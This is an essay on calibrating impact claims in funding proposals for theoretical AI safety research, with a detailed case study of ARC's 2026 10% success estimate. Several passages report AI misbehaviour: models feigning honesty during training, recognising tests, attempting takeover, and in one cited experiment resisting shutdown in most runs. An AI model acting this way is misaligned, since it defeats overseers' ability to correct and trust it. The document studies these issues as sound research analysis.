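# Calibrating impact claims in proposals for speculative theoretical AI safety research

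## What an impact claim for theoretical safety research asserts

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence, especially systems more capable than today's, from causing serious harm. Much of the work is experimental, and researchers train, probe and test existing models. Theoretical safety research is mathematical or conceptual work meant to make advanced AI safe, and its usefulness depends on results nobody has obtained yet. *Theory*, part of the 2025 *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety*, lists nine such agendas, each with four to ten papers. Some researchers try to define mathematically what an agent or a concept is. Others look for proofs that a safety procedure must work given enough data and computing power, or for explanations of a neural network exact enough to predict when it will go wrong.

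People who propose theoretical safety research rarely have a trial result to show a funder. Instead, they offer an impact claim, a statement of how much good the project should do. They usually calculate this by multiplying the chance of success by the benefit if the project succeeds. This is a simple case of expected value, the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability. The benefit is most often a reduction in existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Because this benefit is so large, even a very small chance of success can produce a large expected value, so the claim depends heavily on how accurately that chance is estimated.

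### A theorem about an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its intended action and wait while a human decides whether to press the off switch. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility (a number for how good an outcome is for her), but it is unsure what that utility is.

Suppose the robot puts a 60% chance on the action being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance on −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who knows her own interests will allow the good action and block the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone instead of acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that with a rational human, the robot never gains by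 disabling the switch, and it strictly prefers to wait whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

The conditions matter as much as the result. If the human in the example chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, and the robot does better to act without asking once e exceeds 0.4. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with an imperfectly rational human, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. A condition that is harder to meet is that the robot must already be trying to maximise the human's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that how to build such a robot is itself a difficult open problem.

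### Why the value is hard to price

The benefit of a theorem like this one is remote. Reducing risk would also take further theorems, an engineering method, and a developer willing to use it. Full success is also rare, because theoretical agendas tend to need several hard things to work. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes one such agenda, a plan to estimate how often a model will fail catastrophically by analysing its internal workings instead of sampling its outputs. The plan needs four ingredients. The centre has working algorithms for the first in simple networks. By the researcher's own account, it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem in the second. It will not be able to test techniques for the fourth for years. If each ingredient had an independent 50% chance of success, the chance of all four succeeding would be one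 in sixteen.

Theoretical safety research usually contains both a theorem and an argument that the theorem bears on real AI. Mathematicians can check the theorem's proof, but they have no comparable way to check the argument for its relevance. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith groups mathematics with the normal sciences because its methods of evaluation are strong. He puts conceptual research in a separate category. People can evaluate it only by "just thinking about it", and he finds humanity's record of clear progress in it much weaker.

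Researchers also can't wait for events to settle that argument. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) holds that the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI (roughly, whether it does what people intend) is "not directly measurable", since nobody can safely put the system where it could do serious harm and observe it. Researchers have to use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well these indicate alignment. Experiments eventually corrected physicists' decades-long belief in the ether, but the experiment that corrects a mistake about alignment might itself be a catastrophe.

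### The claim as a product

Whoever says that a theoretical project will reduce existential risk is committed, knowingly or not, to five numbers:

reduction in risk = chance of solving the theory problem × chance that the solution applies to the AI actually built × chance that developers adopt it in time × share of the risk it then removes × share of all this that would not have happened anyway

Each number is conditional on the ones before it. For instance, the chance of adoption is the chance that people would adopt the solution if it existed and fit the AI systems of the time, which may be quite different from an estimate based on present conditions.

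The off-switch theorem solved its problem in 2016, so its first factor is 1, but its impact also depends on whether the solution applies and whether developers adopt it. The solution applies only if someone builds machines that maximise a human's utility under uncertainty. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax", a loss of model performance. A developer under competitive pressure has an obvious reason to avoid that loss.

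The share of risk removed is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how much of the danger comes from AI that resists being switched off. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to comply. If plain instructions can prevent resistance, a theory of shutdown has less risk left to remove. But nothing harmful was at stake in the maths task, so the experiment is weak evidence either way about whether an AI on the way to causing a catastrophe would resist shutdown.

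The last factor turns the total into counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with the project and what would have happened without it. Soares and colleagues posed the shutdown problem in 2015, a year before the off-switch paper, and other people were working on it. Some of the value of any solution would therefore have arisen even if Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had done something else, and it should not be counted as their paper's impact.

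An invented project shows how the arithmetic behaves. The left-hand column holds one set of guesses, and the right-hand column doubles each of them.

| Factor | First guess | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving the theory problem | 5% | 10% |
| Chance that the solution applies to the AI built | 25% | 50% |
| Chance that developers adopt it in time | 40% | 80% |
| Share of the risk it then removes | 20% | 40% |
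| Share that would not have happened anyway | 40% | 80% |
| Product | 0.04% | 1.28% |

Few reviewers could confidently tell a 5% chance of a solution from a 10% chance, and the same is true of most of the other rows. Yet the second product is 32 times the first, because five twofold differences multiply to 32.

Errors in the five factors would distort the product less if they were independent. If each estimate were equally likely to be double or half the true value, the product would be off by only a factor of two in 20 of the 32 possible combinations, and all five estimates would be too high in only one. But the same person usually makes all five estimates, and enthusiasm for an idea is likely to inflate them all. A funder who then picks the largest claims will tend to pick overestimates, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

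The product of the five factors above covers only one route to impact. A failed attempt may still train researchers or show that an approach is hopeless, and these benefits add to the total. But they need their own estimates, and including them doesn't make the estimates of the five factors more accurate.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

The 0.04% in the table is a relative reduction, meaning a share of whatever risk exists. The absolute reduction is the risk before minus the risk after. If existential risk is 10%, a relative reduction of 0.04% lowers it to 9.996%, which is an absolute reduction of 0.004 percentage points, or 0.4 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point). If the risk is of extinction, that reduction saves 320,000 lives in expectation in a population of eight billion, which explains why small chances figure so often in appeals for this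 work.

Medicine has long dealt with confusion between relative and absolute reductions in risk. A drug that lowers the three-year risk of a hip fracture from 10% to 5% halves the risk in relative terms and cuts it by five percentage points in absolute terms. If the risk had started at 2%, halving it would have cut it by one point. Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 review of 35 studies, found that people judge the same benefit to be larger and more persuasive when they see the relative figure. None of the studies involved policy makers or measured what people went on to do, so the finding is limited to impressions. It is still relevant to grant proposals, which depend partly on the impression they make.

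In AI safety the ambiguity is worse because people disagree about the starting risk. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated in May and June 2026 the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Such a catastrophe need not be existential, but the estimates show how much the starting risk matters. A relative reduction of 1% would lower the risk by 2 basis points from the lower figure and by 10 from the higher. Careful claims give the risk before and after the reduction, as the Alignment Research Center's director does in *Returning to ARC*, where "a couple percent" means a fall from 20% to 19.6%. A reader who took the phrase to mean two percentage points would overestimate the benefit fivefold.

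Average and marginal value are also easy to confuse. Suppose ten researchers together have a 5% chance of solving a problem, and an eleventh would raise it to 5.2%. The average contribution of the ten is 0.5 percentage points, but the marginal contribution of the eleventh is 0.2. A donor deciding whether to fund the eleventh should use the marginal figure. Marginal value usually falls as a team grows, because the best people and ideas tend to come first, though it can rise while a team is still too small to function. If another donor would have paid the eleventh researcher's salary anyway, the gift mostly frees that donor's money for something else.

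### Scoring a forecast, and why one project is not enough

The probabilities in an impact claim are forecasts, so they can be judged on calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. For example, about a fifth of the things a well-calibrated person calls 20% likely happen. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) explains that someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

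Suppose three people forecast the success of ten grants, five of which succeed, and each is scored by mean squared error, so lower is better. Ann gives every grant a 50% chance. She is calibrated but has no resolution, and she scores 0.25. Ben gives five grants an 80% chance, of which four succeed, and the other five a 20% chance, of which one succeeds. He is also calibrated, but a funder can use his forecasts to pick out the grants more likely to succeed. Eight of his squared errors are 0.04 and two are 0.64, so he scores 0.16. Cara sorts the grants as Ben does but gives them chances of 100% and 0%. She has the same resolution as Ben but is overconfident. Her two misses each have a squared error of 1, so she scores 0.20.

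The Brier score barely penalizes exaggerated forecasts for long shots. Suppose one project in a hundred succeeds. A forecaster who gives each project a 1% chance scores 0.0099, and one who gives each a 3% chance scores 0.0103, even though the higher forecast triples the impact claim.

A single project provides almost no evidence about calibration. If its proponent gave it a 1% chance of success and it fails, the failure was 99% likely on that estimate and 99.99% likely if the true chance was a hundred times smaller. An observer would need about 300 independent projects without a success to seriously doubt forecasts of 1%, because a run of failures that long has only a 5% chance if the forecasts are right. For forecasts of 10%, the number is 29. Theoretical safety research does not have 300 independent projects. Even Prieto, who had 743 scored forecasts from Open Philanthropy (long the largest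 funder of AI safety work, since renamed Coefficient Giving), found only eight above 90%.

Past long-range forecasts are little help in calibrating impact claims. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for predictions made ten or more years ahead and found that many were too vague to score and few came with probabilities. For example, a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988 didn't define "reliable". Even a precisely worded impact claim has a further problem, because if no catastrophe occurs, nobody will be able to observe whether a given theorem lowered the risk from 10% to 9.996%.

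The remaining option is to score nearer outcomes, such as whether a team proves a named result within two years or whether a developer tries the method. These outcomes test only the early factors of the product. It is also unclear whether skill at forecasting near outcomes carries over to distant ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, in which 38 of the 172 questions have now resolved. Correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, so more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried.

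A funder assessing a proposal needs to know how impact claims become inflated between a researcher's hunch and the number in the application. The funder also needs to know whether funders' predictions of which research will succeed are more accurate than a base rate, which is the frequency of success in a group of similar cases. Finally, the funder needs to know which of three corrections work: shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate back towards what one expected beforehand; choosing a suitable reference class of past cases and starting from its base rate; or staged funding, which means paying in parts and deciding before each further payment whether to continue.

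## The Alignment Research Center's 10 percent claim of 2026

On 4 August 2026, Paul Christiano announced in *Returning to ARC* that he was coming back to run the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory. He had previously led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgements of its answers), and then headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. His post is partly a recruitment notice, and it contains an impact claim that is unusually explicit for theoretical work.

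Christiano thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before such AI makes its researchers obsolete. Including some smaller paths to impact, he thinks ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by "a couple percent", for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the research is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

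### What ARC is trying to build

A neural network is a long calculation whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeatedly changes the weights to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network does on its training examples. An ordinary loss depends only on behaviour in those examples, so an honest model and a model that acts honestly only while it believes it is in training can have the same loss. Christiano wants a loss that also depends on what a model would do in situations nobody can stage in a laboratory, so that training could penalise a model for pretending to be honest.

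Developers usually learn how a model behaves by sampling, which means running it on many inputs and counting the failures. A failure that happens once in ten million uses has less than a one in ten chance of appearing in a million tests, and a capable model may recognise a test and behave well during it. ARC's alternative is a mechanistic estimate, which researchers calculate from the network's inner workings without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles what they have observed.

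Mike Winer, in the Alignment Research Center's overview of its research, illustrates the difference with number theory. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) is assigned +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value. Suppose a check of 1,000 of these numbers finds 520 values of +1 and 480 of −1. Sampling divides the surplus of 40 by 1,000, which gives an estimate of 0.04. Mechanistic estimation starts from the assumption that the two values are equally common and that one number's value gives no information about another's. The 1,000 checks then determine only those numbers' contributions to the total, so the estimate is 40 divided by 2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. Mathematicians have proved that the two values balance out in the long run, and the mechanistic estimate is far closer to the true average.

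ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any neural network design and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights.

Trained networks don't have random weights, so an estimator built for random ones will often be wrong about them. To correct these errors, ARC relies on what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle. If a network behaves in a way that is very unlikely according to the estimator, there must be a structural reason, and whoever finds it can use it to correct the estimator. ARC hopes to automate that search with gradient descent, the same step-by-step adjustment that trains the networks. It also plans to search during training because, according to Winer, most cryptographers believe anyone can scramble a finished program so thoroughly that its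 code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs.

No human could read the resulting explanations. In the comments under his post, Christiano gives the example of an explanation for a chess program. Nobody would learn from the explanation that the program "is not trying to win", but the chance of winning it estimates would drop in games where the program wasn't trying. Similarly, the estimated chance that an investigation would uncover something horribly wrong should jump when a model starts a takeover attempt.

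Christiano says the plan depends on two assumptions. He thinks the first, that everything a network does has a good explanation, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network.

### The arithmetic behind "a couple percent"

Christiano states the total reduction but leaves out some of the factors behind it. Let d be the rise in the chance of success that comes from ARC doing its work now, r the share of takeover risk that success would remove, and s the contribution of the smaller paths. Then

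relative reduction in risk = d × r + s

The left-hand side is 2%, since 0.4 is 2% of 20. Christiano writes only that working now "significantly increases the probability of success" (d) and that success would cut the risk "by a lot" (r). If success would halve the risk and the smaller paths add nothing, d must be 4 percentage points, for example a 10% chance of success with ARC's present work and 6% without it. If the smaller paths instead supply a quarter of the total, d need only be 3 points.

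The table gives the relative reduction for other values of d and r, with s at zero.

| Rise in chance of success (d) | r = 25% | r = 50% | r = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 4 points | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 6 points | 1.5% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 10 points | 2.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Multiplying ARC's full 10% by a 50% reduction in risk would have given 5%, so Christiano has already discounted either for the chance that success would have come anyway or for a smaller benefit.

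Reading "a couple percent" as two percentage points inflates the claim fivefold, to a 10% relative reduction in risk. Christiano's other figures almost rule that out. Leaving aside the smaller paths, d × r could reach 10% only if success removed all of the risk and had no chance of happening without ARC's present work.

An r of 50% requires high values for three of the five factors, because r is the product of applicability, adoption and the share of risk removed. If each is 80%, r is 51%. If each is 60%, r is 22%, and d has to be about 9 points, which is nearly all of ARC's 10%.

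The 2% figure is also for ARC as a whole. Christiano uses it to encourage people to apply for jobs, but an applicant would need to know how much one more hire would add, which he doesn't estimate.

### Networks with random weights

ARC has made the most progress with multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each unit passes on a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Given the distribution of the inputs, ARC's algorithm, called cumulant propagation, calculates summary statistics such as averages and spreads for the first layer, then uses each layer's statistics to calculate the next layer's. It beats sampling for random networks with wide layers, but ARC acknowledges that it breaks down as the number of layers grows.

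In May 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge to find a better method. The prizes eventually totaled $150,000. Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average output of each unit in the last layer. AIcrowd scores each program by multiplying its mean squared error by the share of the computing budget it used, counting any share below half as half. Lower scores are better. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, though ARC wrote beforehand that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

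So far sampling has done better. Phase 1 used networks 32 layers deep and 256 units wide, and the organisers report in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by the contestant jamesrahenry (2026), compares the methods that entrants wrote up. One of these methods, from skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), beat ordinary random sampling by a factor of 4.2 by spacing the sample points in a fixed geometric pattern. A group called Team Puffi entered both a sampling method and a mechanistic one.

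| Phase 1 method | Score (× 10⁻⁷, lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary random sampling | 6.47 |
| skye_nygaard, spaced sampling | 1.55 |
| Team Puffi, spaced sampling with a mechanistic correction | 0.91 |
| Team Puffi, mechanistic estimator | 16.5 |

Team Puffi's mechanistic estimator scored 18 times worse than its sampling entry and 2.6 times worse than ordinary sampling. It still had 77% less error than a version of ARC's cumulant propagation on the same test networks. A mechanistic correction computed from the first nine layers also reduced the sampling entry's error by 17.6%.

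Another contestant measured the best score that the simplest mechanistic methods could reach. A program that knew the exact averages and covariances in every layer would have scored 0.55 and placed about fifth, so methods that track only those quantities couldn't have won.

None of this refutes the matching sampling principle, since a good estimator may exist that nobody found in one summer. ARC had been confident that people could improve its methods significantly, and Team Puffi did. But random networks are supposed to be the easy first step of the plan, and at this depth the published mechanistic methods still did worse than ordinary sampling.

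For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, and said this was to make methods like ARC's more competitive. The change is reasonable for testing a theory of wide networks, and practical language models are also much wider than they are deep. But a mechanistic win in Phase 2 would not overturn the Phase 1 result. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a Phase 2 entry that gave three quarters of the weight to a propagation method and one quarter to sampling, and had 25% less error than its baseline. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, with winners due on 15 November. The prizes for the best score are the relevant test, because ARC awards the separate prize for the best algorithmic idea at its discretion and, under its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, favours mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling.

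### Networks that have learned something

Success with random networks would still leave the harder step of explaining trained ones, because the danger comes from what networks learn. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks, with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The largest that ARC more or less fully understands, according to *AlgZoo*, has 32 weights. Christiano wrote in August that explaining the AlgZoo models "would be a huge milestone for us". A commenter replied that their own tool computes the accuracy of a 432-weight AlgZoo model exactly from its weights, but the tool's code is private.

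A model with a trillion weights is about 30 billion times the size of one with 32. That ratio exaggerates the remaining work if ARC finds a general method, because larger models would then mainly require more computation. Christiano says ARC will give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does. ARC has not yet found such a method, and Winer's admission that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem about structure applies to this search. He writes that continued failure to find good toy examples "will be a huge red flag".

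The 10% is the chance that all of these requirements are met. Suppose the first of Christiano's two bets has a 90% chance of success and the second 40%, which fits his descriptions. Both then succeed 36% of the time, and the remaining requirements, including real-world data and finishing before superhuman AI arrives, need a combined chance of 28% to bring the total to 10%. ARC, which has understood networks of 32 weights, could arrive at that figure only if it expected its research to speed up a great deal. Christiano does expect this, and he is hiring someone to automate ARC's research with AI. A later section discusses AI's effect on hard theoretical problems.

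### A former researcher's objections

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of the agenda. On its blog, ARC recommends his 2025 posts about the agenda's obstacles.

Matolcsi worried most that some behaviour has no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the words appeared together in its training text, and ARC can only accept this as a brute fact. But if ARC also accepts as a brute fact that a model behaves nicely whenever people ask it to, it has skipped the question it set out to answer. He did not see how to decide which behaviours ARC could accept without explanation.

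He also doubted that an automated search would look for the right explanations. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deep explanations could use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory before it found out why the model behaves well.

Matolcsi also questioned the no-coincidence principle. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the Hadamard conjecture, a simple statement about grids of +1s and −1s, to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it. He called it awkward for an alignment agenda to depend on such an argument existing.

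Christiano answered the first two objections after his return. ARC now intends to explain everything that happens in a purely computational setting, such as a chess program playing a known opponent. It will accept brute facts only about data from the outside world, and it will prefer simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model, whereas the supposed fact that a model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC also no longer plans to ration the search for explanations between topics. It wants a single explanation, roughly as large as the model, that develops during training and can answer most questions about the model.

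These replies clarify the plan but don't make it easier. Christiano himself says that the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. The changes also mean that if ARC fails to explain a small network that performs a well-defined task, it can't attribute the failure to brute facts about the world, though another of Matolcsi's former colleagues conceded that any realistic application will eventually have to deal with such facts.

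### Other estimates of ARC's chances

Matolcsi reported that people at ARC usually gave its ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success. Christiano's 10% is at the bottom of that range, even though ARC's blog describes its 2025 progress as the fastest since 2022. The figures may not be comparable, since Christiano's includes an approaching deadline.

Matolcsi's own estimate was about 0%. He admitted that this might sound overconfident, but said that if he raised it only because he feared being overconfident, he would have to go back to work at ARC because the stakes were so large. Large stakes can evidently lower an estimate as well as raise it.

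Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is a founder of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally. Although he has good reason to want the field's most ambitious vision to succeed, he told Robert Wiblin in a 2025 interview that it is probably dead because the technical and practical barriers are too great to overcome in time. Christiano considers that vision very similar to ARC's agenda, though he thinks ARC's version is significantly more likely to succeed. Nanda's judgement is therefore indirect evidence against the 10% claim.

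Prediction markets provide little further evidence. Manifold's *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?* stood at 26% in September 2025, but only five people had traded, with a total volume of 51 units of play money, so almost anyone could have moved the price. The market's bar for success is also lower than Christiano's, because it can resolve to yes if he publicly says that the research substantially advanced alignment, or if the agenda fails but leads to a useful by-product.

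A busier Manifold market, with 17 traders, concerned a definite result. In 2022 ARC had asked whether anyone could formalise the informal reasoning mathematicians use to judge unproved statements, in a way that accepts sound arguments and rejects spurious ones. The market, *Will the problem of heuristic arguments still be an open problem*, resolved to yes in January 2026. By then ARC had put the general problem aside to concentrate on neural networks, so the outcome reflects a change of priorities as well as the problem's difficulty.

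### How much risk success would remove

Christiano's 20–30% estimate affects r. A commenter argued that existing methods already fail to align existing models. Christiano replied that by "break down" he means that developers can no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. By this definition, present methods have not broken down. He added that people could push them much further, and called this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. Developers might cause a takeover by applying adequate methods badly, and a new theory may do little to prevent that.

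An invented example shows how much r depends on the way the risk is split. Suppose that existing methods have a 25% chance of breaking down, that half of those cases end in takeover, and that careless use of adequate methods brings the total risk to 20%. Breakdown then accounts for 12.5 of the 20 points. If ARC's success would remove 80% of those 12.5 points and none of the rest, r is 50%. But if only 30% of breakdowns end in takeover and the total is still 20%, r falls to 30%, and d has to rise from 4 points to 6.7 to give the same 2%.

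Adoption is also uncertain. Because ARC expects to need access throughout training, a developer would have to commit to the method before training a model and pay for the extra computation. Matolcsi raised the case of a developer that only refines a base model it trained years earlier. As he understood ARC's position, this could make the plan fail unless the developer agreed to restart training. Christiano has since joined OpenAI's board, which might help with adoption there.

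Several commenters doubted that the solution would apply to the real problem. One argued that alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves and the circumstances, so no account of the model's weights can determine whether an action was what somebody wanted. Another asked what would ensure that a loss function built from explanations kept the meaning people intended. Christiano replied to the second commenter that ARC is starting with phenomena that have precise definitions and will then move to events people can observe. He said he has some ideas for properties without a good definition, but "it's far from a complete story". The doubt about what people actually want therefore applies to the last stage of the plan, although an estimator that could reliably predict observable disasters would be very valuable even without that stage.

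Others asked whether the method would work for models that keep learning after release, or for many AIs interacting over long periods. One pointed out that compact explanations of how AIs do things might also help people build more efficient ones. That would add a negative term to the calculation, and Christiano's post doesn't include one. Another commenter made a weaker objection, that the whole agenda was a bet on P = NP, the conjecture that problems with easily checked solutions are also easy to solve. Christiano answered that ARC's plan might well fail, but that it isn't really related to P = NP.

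### Why now, and how soon ARC would know

The value of d depends on what would happen if ARC waited. Christiano expects that if existing methods break down, slowing AI development will add months or years, though he thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not. He expects that period to be chaotic, because people will be busy with immediate threats and AI systems may be producing conceptual work that looks good but isn't reliable. Theory that ARC had already developed would then be worth more than theory someone still had to start.

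The main alternative is that AI systems solve the problem themselves. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, an interview published on 16 November, reports that Christiano hopes AIs will solve alignment during a rapid acceleration of AI research. The more likely this is, the less credit ARC can claim for any success, unless its early work enables the AIs to succeed.

In the same interview, Christiano gave a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. If ARC needs more than a year, it can succeed only in the other two thirds of cases, so it would need a 15% chance of success in those cases to have a 10% chance overall.

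ARC says it may learn within 6 to 12 months that its agenda has failed. Outsiders can check this sooner than ARC's other claims, and early evidence of failure would save money for a funder who can stop paying. A year without such evidence would raise the 10% estimate. Suppose a doomed agenda has a 50% chance of being recognized as doomed within a year, and a workable agenda never looks doomed. If the year passes with no sign of failure, the chance of success rises from 10% to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50), or about 18%. If only 30% of doomed agendas would be recognized in that time, it rises to about 14%.

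Researchers can explain away most disappointments, so an update like this is trustworthy only if ARC says beforehand what would count as failure. Christiano's rule about abandoning methods that don't scale is a start. The AlgZoo models are an obvious test, but he hasn't set a deadline for ARC to explain them.

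## Enormous stakes and tiny chances of success

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its goals, so ARC's claim does not rest on a tiny probability. A more general argument would justify research with a far smaller chance of success. According to this argument, the future could contain so many lives that even a minute reduction in existential risk is worth more than almost anything else money can buy. If that is right, someone proposing theoretical research doesn't need to show that it will probably work, or even that it has a one-in-a-million chance.

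### The arithmetic

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He supposes that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can sustain at least a billion people at a time. If each person lives about a century, that allows 10¹⁶ lives. A project that lowers existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ (100 million) lives.

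Bostrom's second calculation includes space settlement and minds that run on computers, which raises the total to 10⁵² lives. He gives this figure only a 1% chance of being correct, which leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives, and considers reducing the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. He values this reduction at "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10²⁰ lives, but 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ is 10³⁰. The printed figure is too low by a factor of ten billion, and a reader who tried to repeat the calculation in the forum post *help me understand this expected value calculation* could not make sense of it. Correcting the figure does not change Bostrom's conclusion.

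Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, apply similar reasoning to AI safety. Strong longtermism is the view that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what people do today. They assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century, and they estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. This spending would lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or by a probability of 10⁻¹² for each $100. Their main estimate of the expected number of future beings is 10²⁴, so each $100 would do as much good as saving a trillion lives. For comparison, they calculate that $100 spent on bednets against malaria saves 0.025 lives.

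Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports estimates of this kind. The 0.1% is well below the 1–10% that experts tend to give, but the 1% is only their own judgement.

### How little the project's chances matter

Greaves and MacAskill address the worry that their numbers are arbitrary by describing a pessimist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001% and thinks $1 billion would prevent only 0.001% of such catastrophes. On these assumptions, the spending is 100,000 times less effective than under their own numbers. The table extends the comparison to all three of their estimates of the size of the future.

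| Expected future lives | Lives saved per $100, their AI estimate | Lives saved per $100, pessimist's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main) | 1 trillion | 10 million |
| 10¹⁸ (low) | 1 million | 10 |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted) | 100 | 0.001 |

The pessimist prefers bednets only in the bottom row. With the main estimate of the future, bednets would be the better choice only if spending $1 billion had less than a 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ chance of preventing a catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill could have overestimated the effect of the money by a factor of 40 trillion without changing their conclusion.

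Estimates of how many people will ever live depend mostly on guesses about unlikely outcomes. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 0.01% chance of biological humans filling the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the expected total, whatever else one believes. An impact estimate that uses this total therefore depends much more on the chance of interstellar settlement than on anything a reviewer could learn about a research proposal.

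Stakes this large also magnify the expected harm from a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose a programme has a one in a trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe and a two in a trillion chance of causing one, perhaps by helping people build more capable AI. With 10²⁴ lives at stake, its expected value is minus a trillion lives. A funder could not determine from any evidence about a research programme which probability is larger.

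The size of the future cancels out when a funder compares two projects that both reduce existential risk. If one lowers the risk a thousand times more per dollar, it is a thousand times better whether the future holds 10¹⁴ lives or 10²⁴. The argument from enormous stakes may persuade a donor to move money from bednets to AI safety, but it does not help a funder choose between two theoretical proposals.

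### Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence, because any chance of infinite happiness outweighs a finite loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described a version with finite stakes in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation, and even 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high.

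Yudkowsky pointed out that a standard way of assigning probabilities makes the threat improbable, but not improbable enough to offset the number of lives at stake. Under this approach, each extra bit of information needed to describe a hypothesis halves its initial probability. But a slightly longer description can name a vastly larger number. The number of threatened lives can therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks, so the least likely stories dominate the expected value.

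*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun claims to have magic powers and promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the man has these powers and will keep his promise, so the expected gain is 100 happy days. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

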